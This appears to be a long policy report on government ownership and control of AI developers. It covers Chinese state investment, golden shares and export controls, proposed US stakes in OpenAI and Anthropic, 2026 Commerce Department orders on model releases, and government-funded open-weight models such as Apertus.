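*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman, 2024) studied this kind of investment on a much larger scale. The researchers matched records of government and private venture capital funds in China to the AI companies the funds backed. Between 2000 and 2023, government funds put about $184 billion into more than 9,600 AI companies. The researchers compared where each type of fund invested, how promising the companies looked beforehand and how they performed afterwards, judging the companies largely by the software they produced.

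Government funds invested across more of the country than private funds, which concentrated on a few rich cities. Government funds also backed companies with weaker records, but those companies later grew faster than the ones private funds chose. Private investors tended to follow the government into a company, especially when the company had a weak record and a fund from its home town had invested in it directly.

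One interpretation is that local officials know things about local companies that investors in Beijing or Shenzhen don't, so their investment is a sign that a company is good. But the funds in the study chose which companies to back rather than investing at random. A company that starts with little software can grow quickly in percentage terms without being especially good. Local governments can also help a company they have backed by buying its products, which would make the investment look wiser than it was.

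The study did not measure openness or safety, and it contains no sign that government funds were trying to influence either. It suggests that the local-government investments in Z.ai were ordinary, because cities were competing to attract promising companies. A city that wants jobs and tax revenue has no obvious interest in whether a model's weights are public.

A government can also shape AI companies as a customer, without buying shares in them. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) examined Chinese facial-recognition companies that won government contracts. Companies whose contracts gave them access to more police surveillance data went on to produce more commercial software than those whose contracts gave them less.

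### Golden shares at internet companies

China has used small stakes with special rights mainly to control online news and video. In 2016 the website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, bought 1.5% of a military-themed website and got a director on its board who could veto content decisions. In 2017, rules for online news services formally introduced such "special management shares".

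State-backed investors then took stakes in larger companies, buying 1% of a Weibo subsidiary in 2020 and 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021. The ByteDance stake came with one of the subsidiary's three board seats, and the Financial Times reported that the state's director had a say in business strategy and could appoint the group's chief censor. In January 2023 a state-backed fund bought 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary. These stakes are larger than the National AI fund's holding in DeepSeek, but the bigger difference is that nobody has reported any special rights at DeepSeek.

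ByteDance's history suggests that golden shares made existing state control more routine. In April 2018, three years before the state took its stake, regulators ordered the company to close a popular joke app. ByteDance's founder apologised publicly and promised to expand his team of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. Once the state had a director inside the company, officials could raise objections earlier and with less disruption.

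Research on golden shares is mostly legal and descriptive, so their effect on what companies do is hard to measure. The evidence on state shareholdings in general is better. *Special Deals from Special Investors* (Bai, Hsieh, Song and Wang, 2020) used registration records for all Chinese companies to trace which private owners had state firms as co-investors, directly or through a chain of other owners. The share of capital held by these connected owners rose by almost 20 percentage points between 2000 and 2019. The largest private owners were the most likely to have direct ties. A state shareholder in China can thus bring protection and favours, which may be why companies often welcome one.

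The state's golden shares don't explain which companies publish their AI models. The state holds such shares in subsidiaries of both ByteDance and Alibaba, which kept their top models closed in mid-2026, but those subsidiaries deal with media. Alibaba published dozens of Qwen models after the state bought its 1% stake.

### Controls that need no shares

A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has to follow the government's 2023 measures on generative AI. Its service must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. If the service could influence public opinion, the company has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator.

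A 2024 technical standard set numerical thresholds for these duties. The developer writes at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of them. The developer also writes at least 500 questions on sensitive subjects that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. The second test stops a developer from passing the first by making the model refuse anything political.

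The party also gives companies guidance that isn't written in any regulation. Any company with three or more party members is expected to have a party branch. In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Homeland Security News Wire's *China’s DeepSee Has Close Ties to Beijing* reports that Liang attended a meeting in January 2025, 17 months before the National AI fund invested, at which Premier Li Qiang collected opinions on his annual report to parliament. The article also cites High-Flyer's status as a "National High-tech Enterprise" as a sign of support at the highest level, but this is weak evidence because hundreds of thousands of Chinese companies have that status and its tax breaks.

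DeepSeek also served Beijing's industrial aims before it had a state shareholder. It had helped Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers make their products better at running large models, and V4 could run on Huawei chips from its release in April 2026.

The strongest recent use of state power involved Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese officials reviewed the deal on security grounds and forced the companies to reverse it, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). This gave the state about as much control over the sale as a golden share would have.

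### Political content inside published weights

The 2023 measures apply only to models offered to the Chinese public, so they do not directly cover weights that an American downloads. But a developer has little reason to train a second model for foreigners, so it trains one that can pass the tests at home and publishes the same weights worldwide.

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On politically sensitive questions, the DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading claims that the Chinese Communist Party promotes four times as often as the American models did.

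CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights on its own servers, without the filter in DeepSeek's app that users have seen delete answers halfway through. The political content must therefore have come from the weights. CAISI is an agency of a rival government and chose the questions, which is a reason for caution about the exact ratio. The basic finding is easier to trust because anyone can download the models and check it.

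The state fund cannot have caused this, because it invested nine months later. The content rules are a much better explanation, perhaps along with the mix of Chinese text the models were trained on.

A user who has the weights can undo much of the censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 on about 300 subjects that Chinese developers censor and published the result as R1 1776. Retraining takes skill and computing power, and most users run the model as it comes. Chinese content rules therefore still have some effect on them after the developer has lost control of the copies.

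These trained-in limits may also make officials more relaxed about companies publishing model weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, doubts that Beijing would worry much about dissidents using an open model. The models already have some political limits trained into them, the best ones need very expensive hardware, and anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience still has to use platforms that check users' identities.

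### Has Beijing limited open release?

Beijing has not banned open releases, but it has had a system for monitoring them since October 2026. Webster argues that the government did not see DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since it could always have stopped companies from publishing weights. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI as well as security and control.

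By then the commerce ministry had already led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about curbing foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, Reuters reported in July (The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026)). The talks covered both open and closed models, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, and any limits might have applied only to future releases.

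On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited or restricted technology exports. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the ministries' authority comes from the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on importing and exporting technology.

Companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of these conditions:

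- its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on certain measures at the time of export.

ChinaTalk reports that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is a fifth of the first threshold. The size threshold is more relevant because it would apply to Kimi K3 and a few models from Alibaba and Baidu, though not to anything DeepSeek had released by October. The ranking test could apply to almost any leading model, because the draft does not specify which rankings count and includes usage and training efficiency as well as performance.

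The draft also exempts technology that is already public, so nobody would have to recall K3. A company that wants to publish a restricted model would get an "automatic" licence, which the ministry says would let it register and go ahead. Colville writes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the government usually takes ten working days to grant automatic licences for imported goods, and that no procedure yet exists for technology. Colville expects officials to monitor open releases more than obstruct them, but notes that the ministries could later use the same process to delay or block one.

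For now, only the duty to register is in force. It covers licensing model weights for use abroad, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). In early December, lawyers still described the rest as a proposal (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026)). Within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed the procedures for publishing models and authorising their use overseas, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster (The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026)). Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reported that MiniMax confirmed it had registered some recent and forthcoming models.

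The draft would still give companies a slight incentive to keep their models closed. A developer would need a licence, even if an automatic one, to publish a restricted model's weights, but not to sell foreigners access to the model through its own service. The outright bans include certain AI tools for generating malicious code, which gives developers a reason to remove dangerous hacking abilities before publishing.

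Some have done so. Ding and Anderson reported that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of new models in the weeks after the draft appeared, and Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing its weights. The draft may have influenced Alibaba, but the company had also kept its top model closed that spring, when DeepSeek and Moonshot were still publishing theirs. Transpacifica interpreted the earlier decision as a sign of business strategy.

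DeepSeek will probably come under the new licensing system soon. ChinaTalk expects the next models from several developers, including DeepSeek, to pass 2 trillion parameters. If the ministries adopt the draft unchanged, Liang will need a licence to keep his promise to investors, and officials will be able to grant it without the National AI fund's vote.

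## What would change if a government owned part of the AI companies it regulates?

A small stake would add little to the US government's power over AI companies, but it would change the government's incentives. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models by sending a letter, though the government owned no Anthropic shares. A government with shares could send the same letter, but it would lose money if the share price then fell.

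### The American proposals

OpenAI helped start the discussion in April 2026, when it proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI developers and companies that use AI, and could pay the returns to American citizens. On 5 June, President Trump confirmed that officials were considering public stakes in leading AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI would donate shares to a similar fund and that White House officials had been discussing the idea with Sam Altman for more than a year.

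In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was in talks to hand over 5% of the company, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI also suggested that other large AI companies do the same. The shares would probably go to a fund modelled on Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

Anthropic's "digital dividend" would also send money to Americans, but the money would come from taxes on AI companies, so the government would own no stake in them. Senator Bernie Sanders went much further than either company, calling for a 50% public stake in large AI companies, with government representatives on their boards.

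None of these plans is known to have led to a deal or a law by late November. When TIME asked Trump whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A person familiar with the matter had told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration. The Public Wealth Fund and the digital dividend are still proposals, and the dividend would need Congress to pass a tax.

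Trump has since talked about a stake in Nvidia instead. He told CNBC on 23 November that he would have loved one but did not want to get sued, and that it was "probably not too late", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA*. Any deal will now face more scrutiny. The administration has taken stakes in 41 companies without asking Congress, and the Democrats who will control Congress in 2027 are expected to investigate those stakes, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

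A 5% government stake in AI companies could be worth many billions of dollars but would pay each American little. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in the autumn. At that valuation, 5% would be worth $70 billion, or about $206 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 4% of its value a year, each person would get about $8 a year. In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke value 5% of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together at about $800 billion, which would pay each person about $94 a year on the same assumptions.

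Existing shareholders would bear the cost. If OpenAI issued new shares to the fund, Microsoft, MGX and every other existing owner would each lose a twentieth of their percentage stake.

### What happened at Intel

In August 2025, Intel agreed to sell the US government 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, when the market price was about $24.80. The government got 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, and it paid with money it had already awarded to Intel. $5.7 billion was unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chipmaking, and $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military.

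About two weeks before the deal, Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Trump said he then suggested the 10% stake to Tan, who agreed. The stake was more a result of the government's influence over Intel than a source of it, because the government was already powerful enough to get the shares on good terms.

The government agreed to vote with Intel's board in most cases, but other terms of the deal may affect Intel's decisions more than votes would. The government can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if the company stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. Selling that business could therefore cost Intel's other shareholders a lot of money. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said soon after the deal that the government did not want the company to sell the business or spin it off.

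The government also gave up some control when it became an owner. It cancelled terms on $2.2 billion of earlier grants that would have let it reclaim money or share in profits.

There is no clear public case of the government using its Intel shares to change a company decision. Its golden share in US Steel, which lets it veto certain decisions, has had a more visible effect. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that US Steel had dropped a plan to stop production at an Illinois plant after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company the administration would not allow it. If the government wanted a say in an AI company's releases, a single share with a veto would be far more useful than a 5% stake without one.

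### The case for a stake

Supporters say the public should share in the gains because it helped create them. Joseph Blasi, who teaches corporate governance at Rutgers University, told Reuters that companies built AI on public data, research and infrastructure. The government already takes 21% of American companies' taxable profits, but OpenAI is losing money and has little profit to tax. Its shares can still rise in value, so a stake would let the public benefit years before a profits tax raised much. The public would also lose if the shares fell.

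A government stake might also make AI companies more acceptable to the public. Kalash argues that giving up a little equity could be cheaper for them than punitive regulation or antitrust action. That explains why a company might offer shares, but it is also a reason to distrust the offer. OpenAI's talks became public while it was preparing a stock market listing, and about a week after it had delayed a model at the government's request.

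The argument that a stake would give the government a say in safety decisions is much weaker, because ordinary shares give their holders little power over the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic. To get the influence Sanders wants, Congress would have to change how these companies choose their boards as well as who owns them.

### When a regulator profits from a company

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, told CBS News that a government with shares is like a referee with a stake in the teams. Suppose officials were considering an order that would protect the public but reduce OpenAI's value by 10%. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, a fund with a 5% stake would lose $7 billion. That is only about 0.1% of annual federal spending, so it shouldn't decide the matter. But officials would also have to explain the loss. If the fund paid dividends, which make public ownership popular,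 strict regulation would be unpopular because every citizen would receive a smaller cheque.

Corporation tax creates a milder version of this conflict, since the government collects less when a company earns less. But the tax also applies to OpenAI's competitors. If customers move from OpenAI to a rival, the government may collect the same tax, but its shares in OpenAI lose value. A government that owned only OpenAI would therefore have a reason to favour it in contracts, chip supply and antitrust cases. Having all six large companies give up 5%, as Altman suggested, would reduce the incentive to favour one of them, but officials would still have a reason to protect the six from smaller rivals and foreign developers.

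The government already profits from some of its own licensing decisions. Under a January 2026 rule, companies that receive case-by-case approval to sell certain AI chips to China must pay the government a share of the proceeds, which Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* puts at around 15% to 20%. At 15%, approving $1 billion of sales would earn the Treasury $150 million. Owning part of Nvidia as well would give the government a stronger incentive to approve sales.

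The US government has agreed to take roughly 2% of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala owns about 73%, according to The National's *What's inside the Trump administration's $27bn portfolio?* (2026). This would create another conflict of interest, because the US government would own shares alongside a UAE fund while deciding which advanced chips the UAE can buy.

Critics also fear that politicians would use a stake to influence what a model tells its users. A small shareholding would be a poor tool for this, and governments have better ones. In November 2026 the White House helped get Jensen Huang reinstated as Nvidia's chief executive, although the government owned none of the company. An official stake could make such intervention look more normal, because the government could say it was protecting its investment.

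Indranil Bandyopadhyay of the research firm Forrester told Reuters that other countries could demand their own stakes before letting American AI companies into their markets. After its deal with the US government, Intel warned investors that having the government as a large shareholder could hurt its sales abroad.

### Would the proposed safeguards work?

Kalash proposes that the government hold any stake through a separate fund, with its votes capped or suspended and strict limits on how it treats the company. Non-voting shares would address only the least serious part of the problem, because the government's votes would hardly matter anyway and it would gain just as much from a rising share price without them.

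A separate fund would help more, particularly if its managers had fixed terms and a duty to consider only returns. Norway's sovereign wealth fund is the obvious model, but it invests only outside Norway, so Norway's ministers rarely regulate the companies in its portfolio. An American AI fund would invest mainly in companies that its own government regulates. Norway's fund also holds shares in thousands of companies, which makes any one of them less important. An American fund could diversify too by exchanging its AI shares for a broad portfolio over several years, though it would then give up some of the AI gains it was created to capture.

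Institutional firewalls would keep the fund's managers away from the officials who write rules, buy services and investigate companies. They would do little to restrain a president who can speak to all those officials and negotiates the deals himself. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations complained that Washington's portfolio has "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer", according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. An act of Congress would be harder to ignore than a promise from the administration, and could require the fund to publish its contacts with regulators.

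Some of Kalash's other rules would be easier to check. Open tenders would let losing bidders challenge a contract awarded to a company the government partly owns. A ban on rescuing a failing AI company would be clear, but a future Congress could repeal it and would face pressure to do so if millions of people held a share through the fund.

### How the government restricted models without owning shares

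In 2026 the US government affected model releases through formal orders and informal requests. The main steps, including the abandoned 2025 rule, were:

| Date | Action | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Rule controlling exports of the most capable closed models' weights | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The Commerce Department never enforced it |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive order on testing models before release | President's authority over federal agencies; voluntary for developers | Developers could give officials access up to 30 days before release |
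| 12 June 2026 | Letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before foreigners could use its Mythos and Fable models | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | Anthropic disabled the models for everyone |
| 26 June 2026 | Letter exempting trusted partners | Same as the 12 June letter | Selected US organisations could use Mythos 5 |
| 26 June 2026 | Request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 | No binding order | OpenAI gave about 20 partners early access |
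| 30 June 2026 | Letter ending Anthropic's licence requirement | Same as the 12 June letter | Foreign users regained Fable 5 on 1 July |
| 19 November 2026 | Rule on advanced chips and remote computing | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | The department removed the unused export category for weights |

The letter of 12 June applied to every foreign citizen, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off worldwide. Officials worried that users could get around the models' safeguards and obtain help with hacking. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

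The Commerce Department often sends companies private letters like this, but they usually concern chips or equipment for particular foreign buyers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on the department's powers to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and to stop exports that might help foreign military intelligence. The department used these existing legal powers in a new way by treating the model itself as controlled technology and a foreigner's use of a model on an American server as an export. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote use of cloud software was generally not an export.

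An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the restriction 18 days after imposing it, which gave the court less reason to rule on that argument. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access to controlled technology, which suggests that its existing authority was at least doubtful.

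Amazon, Anthropic's largest outside shareholder, may have influenced the order. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models' safeguards with the White House before the letter went out. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, would not confirm or deny this to Congress and said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). If the report is right, Amazon had more influence by talking to a regulator than it could have had by voting its shares.

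OpenAI's case was less formal. The company showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and, at their request, released the model first to a small group of partners. Park reports in *The Federal Gate* that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The June executive order expressly created no mandatory licensing for new models, so OpenAI could in principle have refused. But it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and Kessler later said companies knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

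The department's November rule concerns chips and the data centres that rent out computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also removed the export category for model weights that the previous administration had created. That leaves no standing export rule written specifically for closed weights, although the department could still send a developer a letter like the one Anthropic received.

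### What 5% would add

A 5% stake would not help the government stop a release. The Commerce Department needed no shareholder votes to act against Anthropic, and its order took effect within a day. A stake would also give the government little new information, because it already tests models before release and a shareholder's usual rights cover accounts and board records, not model weights.

The most useful new power might be the right to sue. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, which lets shareholders with at least 2% of a private company sue if its directors fail to balance profit with the company's stated public purpose. At a listed company, $2 million of shares can be enough. A government fund with 5% of OpenAI could therefore argue in court that its directors had neglected safety. But courts give directors a lot of freedom in balancing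 these interests, and a lawsuit would take far longer than an export order.

A government's shares could also outlast its policies. The Commerce Department can withdraw an order in an afternoon, as it did with Anthropic's, while a fund would keep its shares after an election unless somebody sold them. Lasting ownership would matter most if the shares came with a contract. For example, the government could provide public computing power in exchange for the right to require outside safety tests, and keep that right under later administrations.

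### Would an owner want the weights published?

Owning shares would probably make a government slightly less willing to see a company publish its best model. Suppose publication reduced OpenAI's value by 20%, because customers could run the model without paying the company. At the $1.4 trillion valuation, a fund holding 5% of the company would lose $14 billion. Security officials already have another reason to be cautious, because an order like Anthropic's works only while the developer controls the model.

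Owning shares would matter most when officials thought a model was safe to publish. They would have no security reason to object, but they might still worry about lost revenue. They might also object to a competitor's release. If the government owned part of OpenAI and a start-up released the weights of a model that matched OpenAI's paid service, OpenAI could lose customers, and officials could be tempted to exaggerate the security risk to protect the public's investment.

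Altman's plan for six companies would complicate this because it includes Nvidia, which can sell chips to anyone who runs an open-weight model. A fund that owned both companies might lose money on OpenAI and gain some of it back on Nvidia. The effect on OpenAI's own top models would also be small, because the company already keeps them closed without a government shareholder.

A government that wanted more openness could require it in the contract. For example, a company might have to publish each model's weights two years after release if outside testers found no serious danger. Neither the reported 5% offer nor the Intel deal contains a term like this.

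## Why do governments pay for open-weight models?

Governments pay for open-weight models mostly because they want their own public bodies, companies and researchers to have AI that no foreign supplier can take away. Publishing the weights also attracts users abroad and lets outsiders check what public money bought. These governments have given up little by publishing so far, because none of the models was the world's best at release and few customers would have paid much for exclusive access.

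### Who pays and what they publish

| Model | Public funder and amount | What is public | Licence | Recent release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | Abu Dhabi, through the Technology Innovation Institute; unknown | Weights and part of the training data | Mostly the institute's own, based on Apache 2.0 | Falcon-H1R, January 2026 |
| K2 | Abu Dhabi, through MBZUAI; unknown | Weights, code and training data | Apache 2.0 | K2 Horizon, September 2026 |
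| ALLaM | Saudi Arabia, through its data and AI authority and later Humain; unknown | Weights of a 7-billion-parameter model | Apache 2.0 | 7B preview, early 2025 |
| Apertus | Switzerland; about CHF 20 million for the wider initiative, plus supercomputer time | Weights, code, training data and intermediate versions | Apache 2.0 | Apertus 1.5, July 2026 |
| South Korea's sovereign models | Ministry of Science and ICT; about 530 billion won planned | Weights | Varies by company | First-round models, around January 2026 |
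| Sarvam | India; about 990 million rupees ($11 million) in subsidised computing | Weights | Apache 2.0 | 30B and 105B models, March 2026 |
| Mistral | France, through Bpifrance's minority shareholding; unknown | Weights of many models, but not all | Apache 2.0 for Mistral Large 3 | Mistral Large 3, December 2025 |

Government-funded models described as "open" come with a wide range of licence terms. When the Technology Innovation Institute published Falcon 40B in May 2023, it asked commercial users for 10% of any revenue above $1 million. It dropped the royalty within days and switched to Apache 2.0. A few months later it released the much larger Falcon 180B under a licence that required companies to get the institute's permission before selling hosted access to the model.

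South Korea's programme is unusual because it ties government support to openness. The science ministry chose five teams in August 2025 and gave them chips, data and money to build models from scratch. In return, it expects them to publish models that other companies can use commercially. The ministry's target is for the models to reach 95% of the performance of the leading global models.

India may take a stake in Sarvam, mainly in return for giving the company cheap access to chips. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) stated that India had not yet released a fully home-grown foundation model. Sarvam has since published two that it trained from scratch.

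Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. Mistral is a private company with a state-linked minority shareholder, Bpifrance, which has backed it since 2023. Private investors and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led Mistral's main funding rounds, so Singh and Sengupta overstate the French state's part when they call the company "public funded". In most of the other cases, governments paid for research or computing. A university or public laboratory that receives a grant has no shareholders who lose revenue when it gives the result away, so whether the money is a grant or an equity investment may influence openness more than whether it comes from a state.

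### How the Swiss built Apertus

Switzerland's two federal technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The Swiss Confederation funded and supported it, according to USI's *Apertus* (2025). The first version came out in September 2025 in 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter sizes. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) documents its training in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat it.

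The most unusual rule concerned consent. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. Developers who follow the file usually use the version in place when the page was collected. The Swiss team instead applied the January 2025 versions to pages collected as far back as 2013. If a newspaper began blocking AI crawlers in 2024, the team also removed its articles from 2015. The rule cut about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages.

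The team checked the million largest English domains and the million largest non-English ones, and treated a missing file as permission. It also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, included code only if it had a permissive licence, and discarded the most toxic 5% of documents in each of nine languages.

To keep Apertus from reproducing its training text word for word, the team used a method called the Goldfish objective. A language model normally learns by predicting every token (a word or part of a word) in a passage. This method leaves some tokens, about 2% for Apertus, out of the training score, so the model never fully learns the exact sequence. The researchers tested it by adding passages from out-of-copyright books to the data and repeating some of them up to 128 times. The method strongly suppressed word-for-word recall even of the repeated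 passages.

The larger model was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the data was not in English. Training took 6.74 × 10²⁴ calculations and around 6 million GPU hours, on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips at once. The electricity alone cost more than a million Swiss francs, according to SATW's *Compliant by design*. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per GPU hour, the main run would have cost $15 million, which is about what Anthropic was spending on computing every nine hours in mid-2026.

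### How well Apertus performed

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus with other models before any of them were trained as chatbots. The scores below are percentages of correct answers. MMLU is a set of exam questions in English, and Global-MMLU contains translations of them. INCLUDE uses regional exam questions in 44 languages, and XCOPA tests everyday reasoning about cause and effect in several languages.

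| Model | Training data published? | MMLU | Global-MMLU | INCLUDE | XCOPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Yes | 65.2 | 58.2 | 57.0 | 69.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Yes | 71.9 | 57.4 | 50.6 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 75.9 | 69.8 | 64.1 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | No | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.7 | 68.2 |

Apertus had the best XCOPA score of any model tested, but it scored well below Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on knowledge tests. After chatbot training, it solved 30.8% of the problems in a standard mathematics test, compared with 67.8% for Qwen2.5 72B.

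Apertus and Meta's Llama took a similar number of calculations to train, because both have 70 billion parameters and were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so a small budget doesn't explain the gap between them. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, is as open as Apertus and beat it on English knowledge with roughly a sixth of the computing, so publishing the data doesn't fully explain the gap either. More of Apertus's training went to other languages, which probably weakened its English. The Swiss team also admitted that it had no time to work out the best learning rate (how much the model changes at each step) at full scale.

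The consent rules probably hurt more than the 8% loss suggests, because the publishers that block crawlers tend to have the best writing. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a government-backed programme that has adapted Apertus, told Swissinfo that truly open developers are unlikely to be able to use some data, and that this affects performance. Ibrahim (2026) reported his comments in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

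CSCS and the two universities released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. They trained the existing smaller model on another 4 trillion tokens and the larger one on another 2 trillion. The new version can process images and audio, and has an optional mode in which it reasons before answering. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) reports that this mode raised the 8-billion-parameter model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points, but that fully open models still trail models released with only their weights.

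### What weights alone leave out

Mistral Large 3 has the same licence as Apertus, but Mistral hasn't published the model's training data. A hospital could retrain either model on medical notes. With Apertus, but not Mistral Large 3, it could also check whether a particular medical textbook was in the training data or, if it could afford to, remove a suspect source and train the model again.

Xu and colleagues say a fully open developer should publish its model's weights, data, code, training recipes and values. The last means a charter that describes how the model should behave. Publishing the charter lets users compare the model's answers with it.

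Full openness still comes with some conditions. Users must give an email address and accept a use policy before downloading the new model, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*. This requirement applies only to the official copy, since the licence lets anyone who has the weights pass them on. The initiative also advises users to download fresh weights every six months so that their copies reflect people's requests to delete personal data, but it cannot make them do so.

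Publishing everything does not make a model safe either. Apertus 70B complied with 31.9% of the harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard test. Qwen2.5 72B complied with 10.6% and Llama 3.3 70B with 38.8%, and neither model's developer had published its training data.

### The reasons for publishing

Developers have been more explicit about their reasons than ministers have. Their accounts call for some caution, because a laboratory that depends on public grants tends to describe its work in terms its government likes.

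Governments most often pay for open-weight models to depend less on foreign suppliers. Xu and colleagues present open, publicly built AI as "the alternative to dependence on a few providers", and India's AI programme aims to "ensure tech sovereignty" (quoted in Singh and Sengupta). A government could get much of this independence by owning a closed model. But publishing the model also lets others in the country, such as a town council or small company, take a copy without negotiating a contract and keep using it if the government stops funding the project.

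The canton of Ticino's migration office handles personal documents in several languages. The canton decided to move their translation to Apertus so that sensitive papers would not go to a commercial provider.

This independence is partial, however. Apertus needed thousands of American chips, and SATW considers Switzerland fortunate to have bought them before the US government restricted exports. MBZUAI built the first version of K2 Think on a Chinese model, Qwen2.5, whose weights Alibaba had published.

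Supporting local languages is another motive. Romansh, one of Switzerland's four national languages, has only tens of thousands of speakers, so a commercial developer would earn very little by supporting it well. Arabic offers a much larger market. Singh and Sengupta note that more than 400 million people use it daily, but argue that models built mainly around English struggle with its dialects and cultural context. A Gulf government could address that with a closed model too, but open weights matter more when a language's speakers live in many countries, because developers in Morocco or Iraq can adapt a Gulf model to their own dialects.

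Some funders also want influence abroad. Eric Xing's statement that important technology should be "built with the world" was partly an invitation to foreign developers. The Technology Innovation Institute quickly backed down on royalties, which suggests that it valued users more than licence income. AI Singapore chose Apertus for its SEA-LION project, which adapts models to Southeast Asian languages, because it needed to know exactly which data the developers had used.

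Download counts exaggerate this kind of success. Ibrahim reported that Apertus had passed 4 million downloads in its first year, but its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of only about 70 outside deployments and just over 100 adapted versions. Liip, a Zurich agency that tested the model for answering citizens' questions, had not used it for any client.

Attracting and training researchers is a more modest aim, and easier to achieve. EPFL's launch statement, *Apertus*, calls the model "a means of strengthening AI expertise". SATW says that students at EPFL and ETH Zurich can work on a modern AI model during their studies, an opportunity few students have. Publishing the code and data gives students elsewhere some of that experience.

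The need to justify public spending is harder to find stated explicitly as a reason, but South Korea shows how it works. In early 2026, outside developers examined the weights that government-funded teams had published and found that part of Naver's model closely matched a component of Alibaba's Qwen. The programme was paying for models built from scratch, and the ministry dropped Naver's team. Another team, Upstage, faced a similar accusation about a Z.ai model and answered it by showing its training records in public. The copied component would have been much harder for outsiders to spot if the teams had offered their models only as a service.

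### Do governments publish only what trails?

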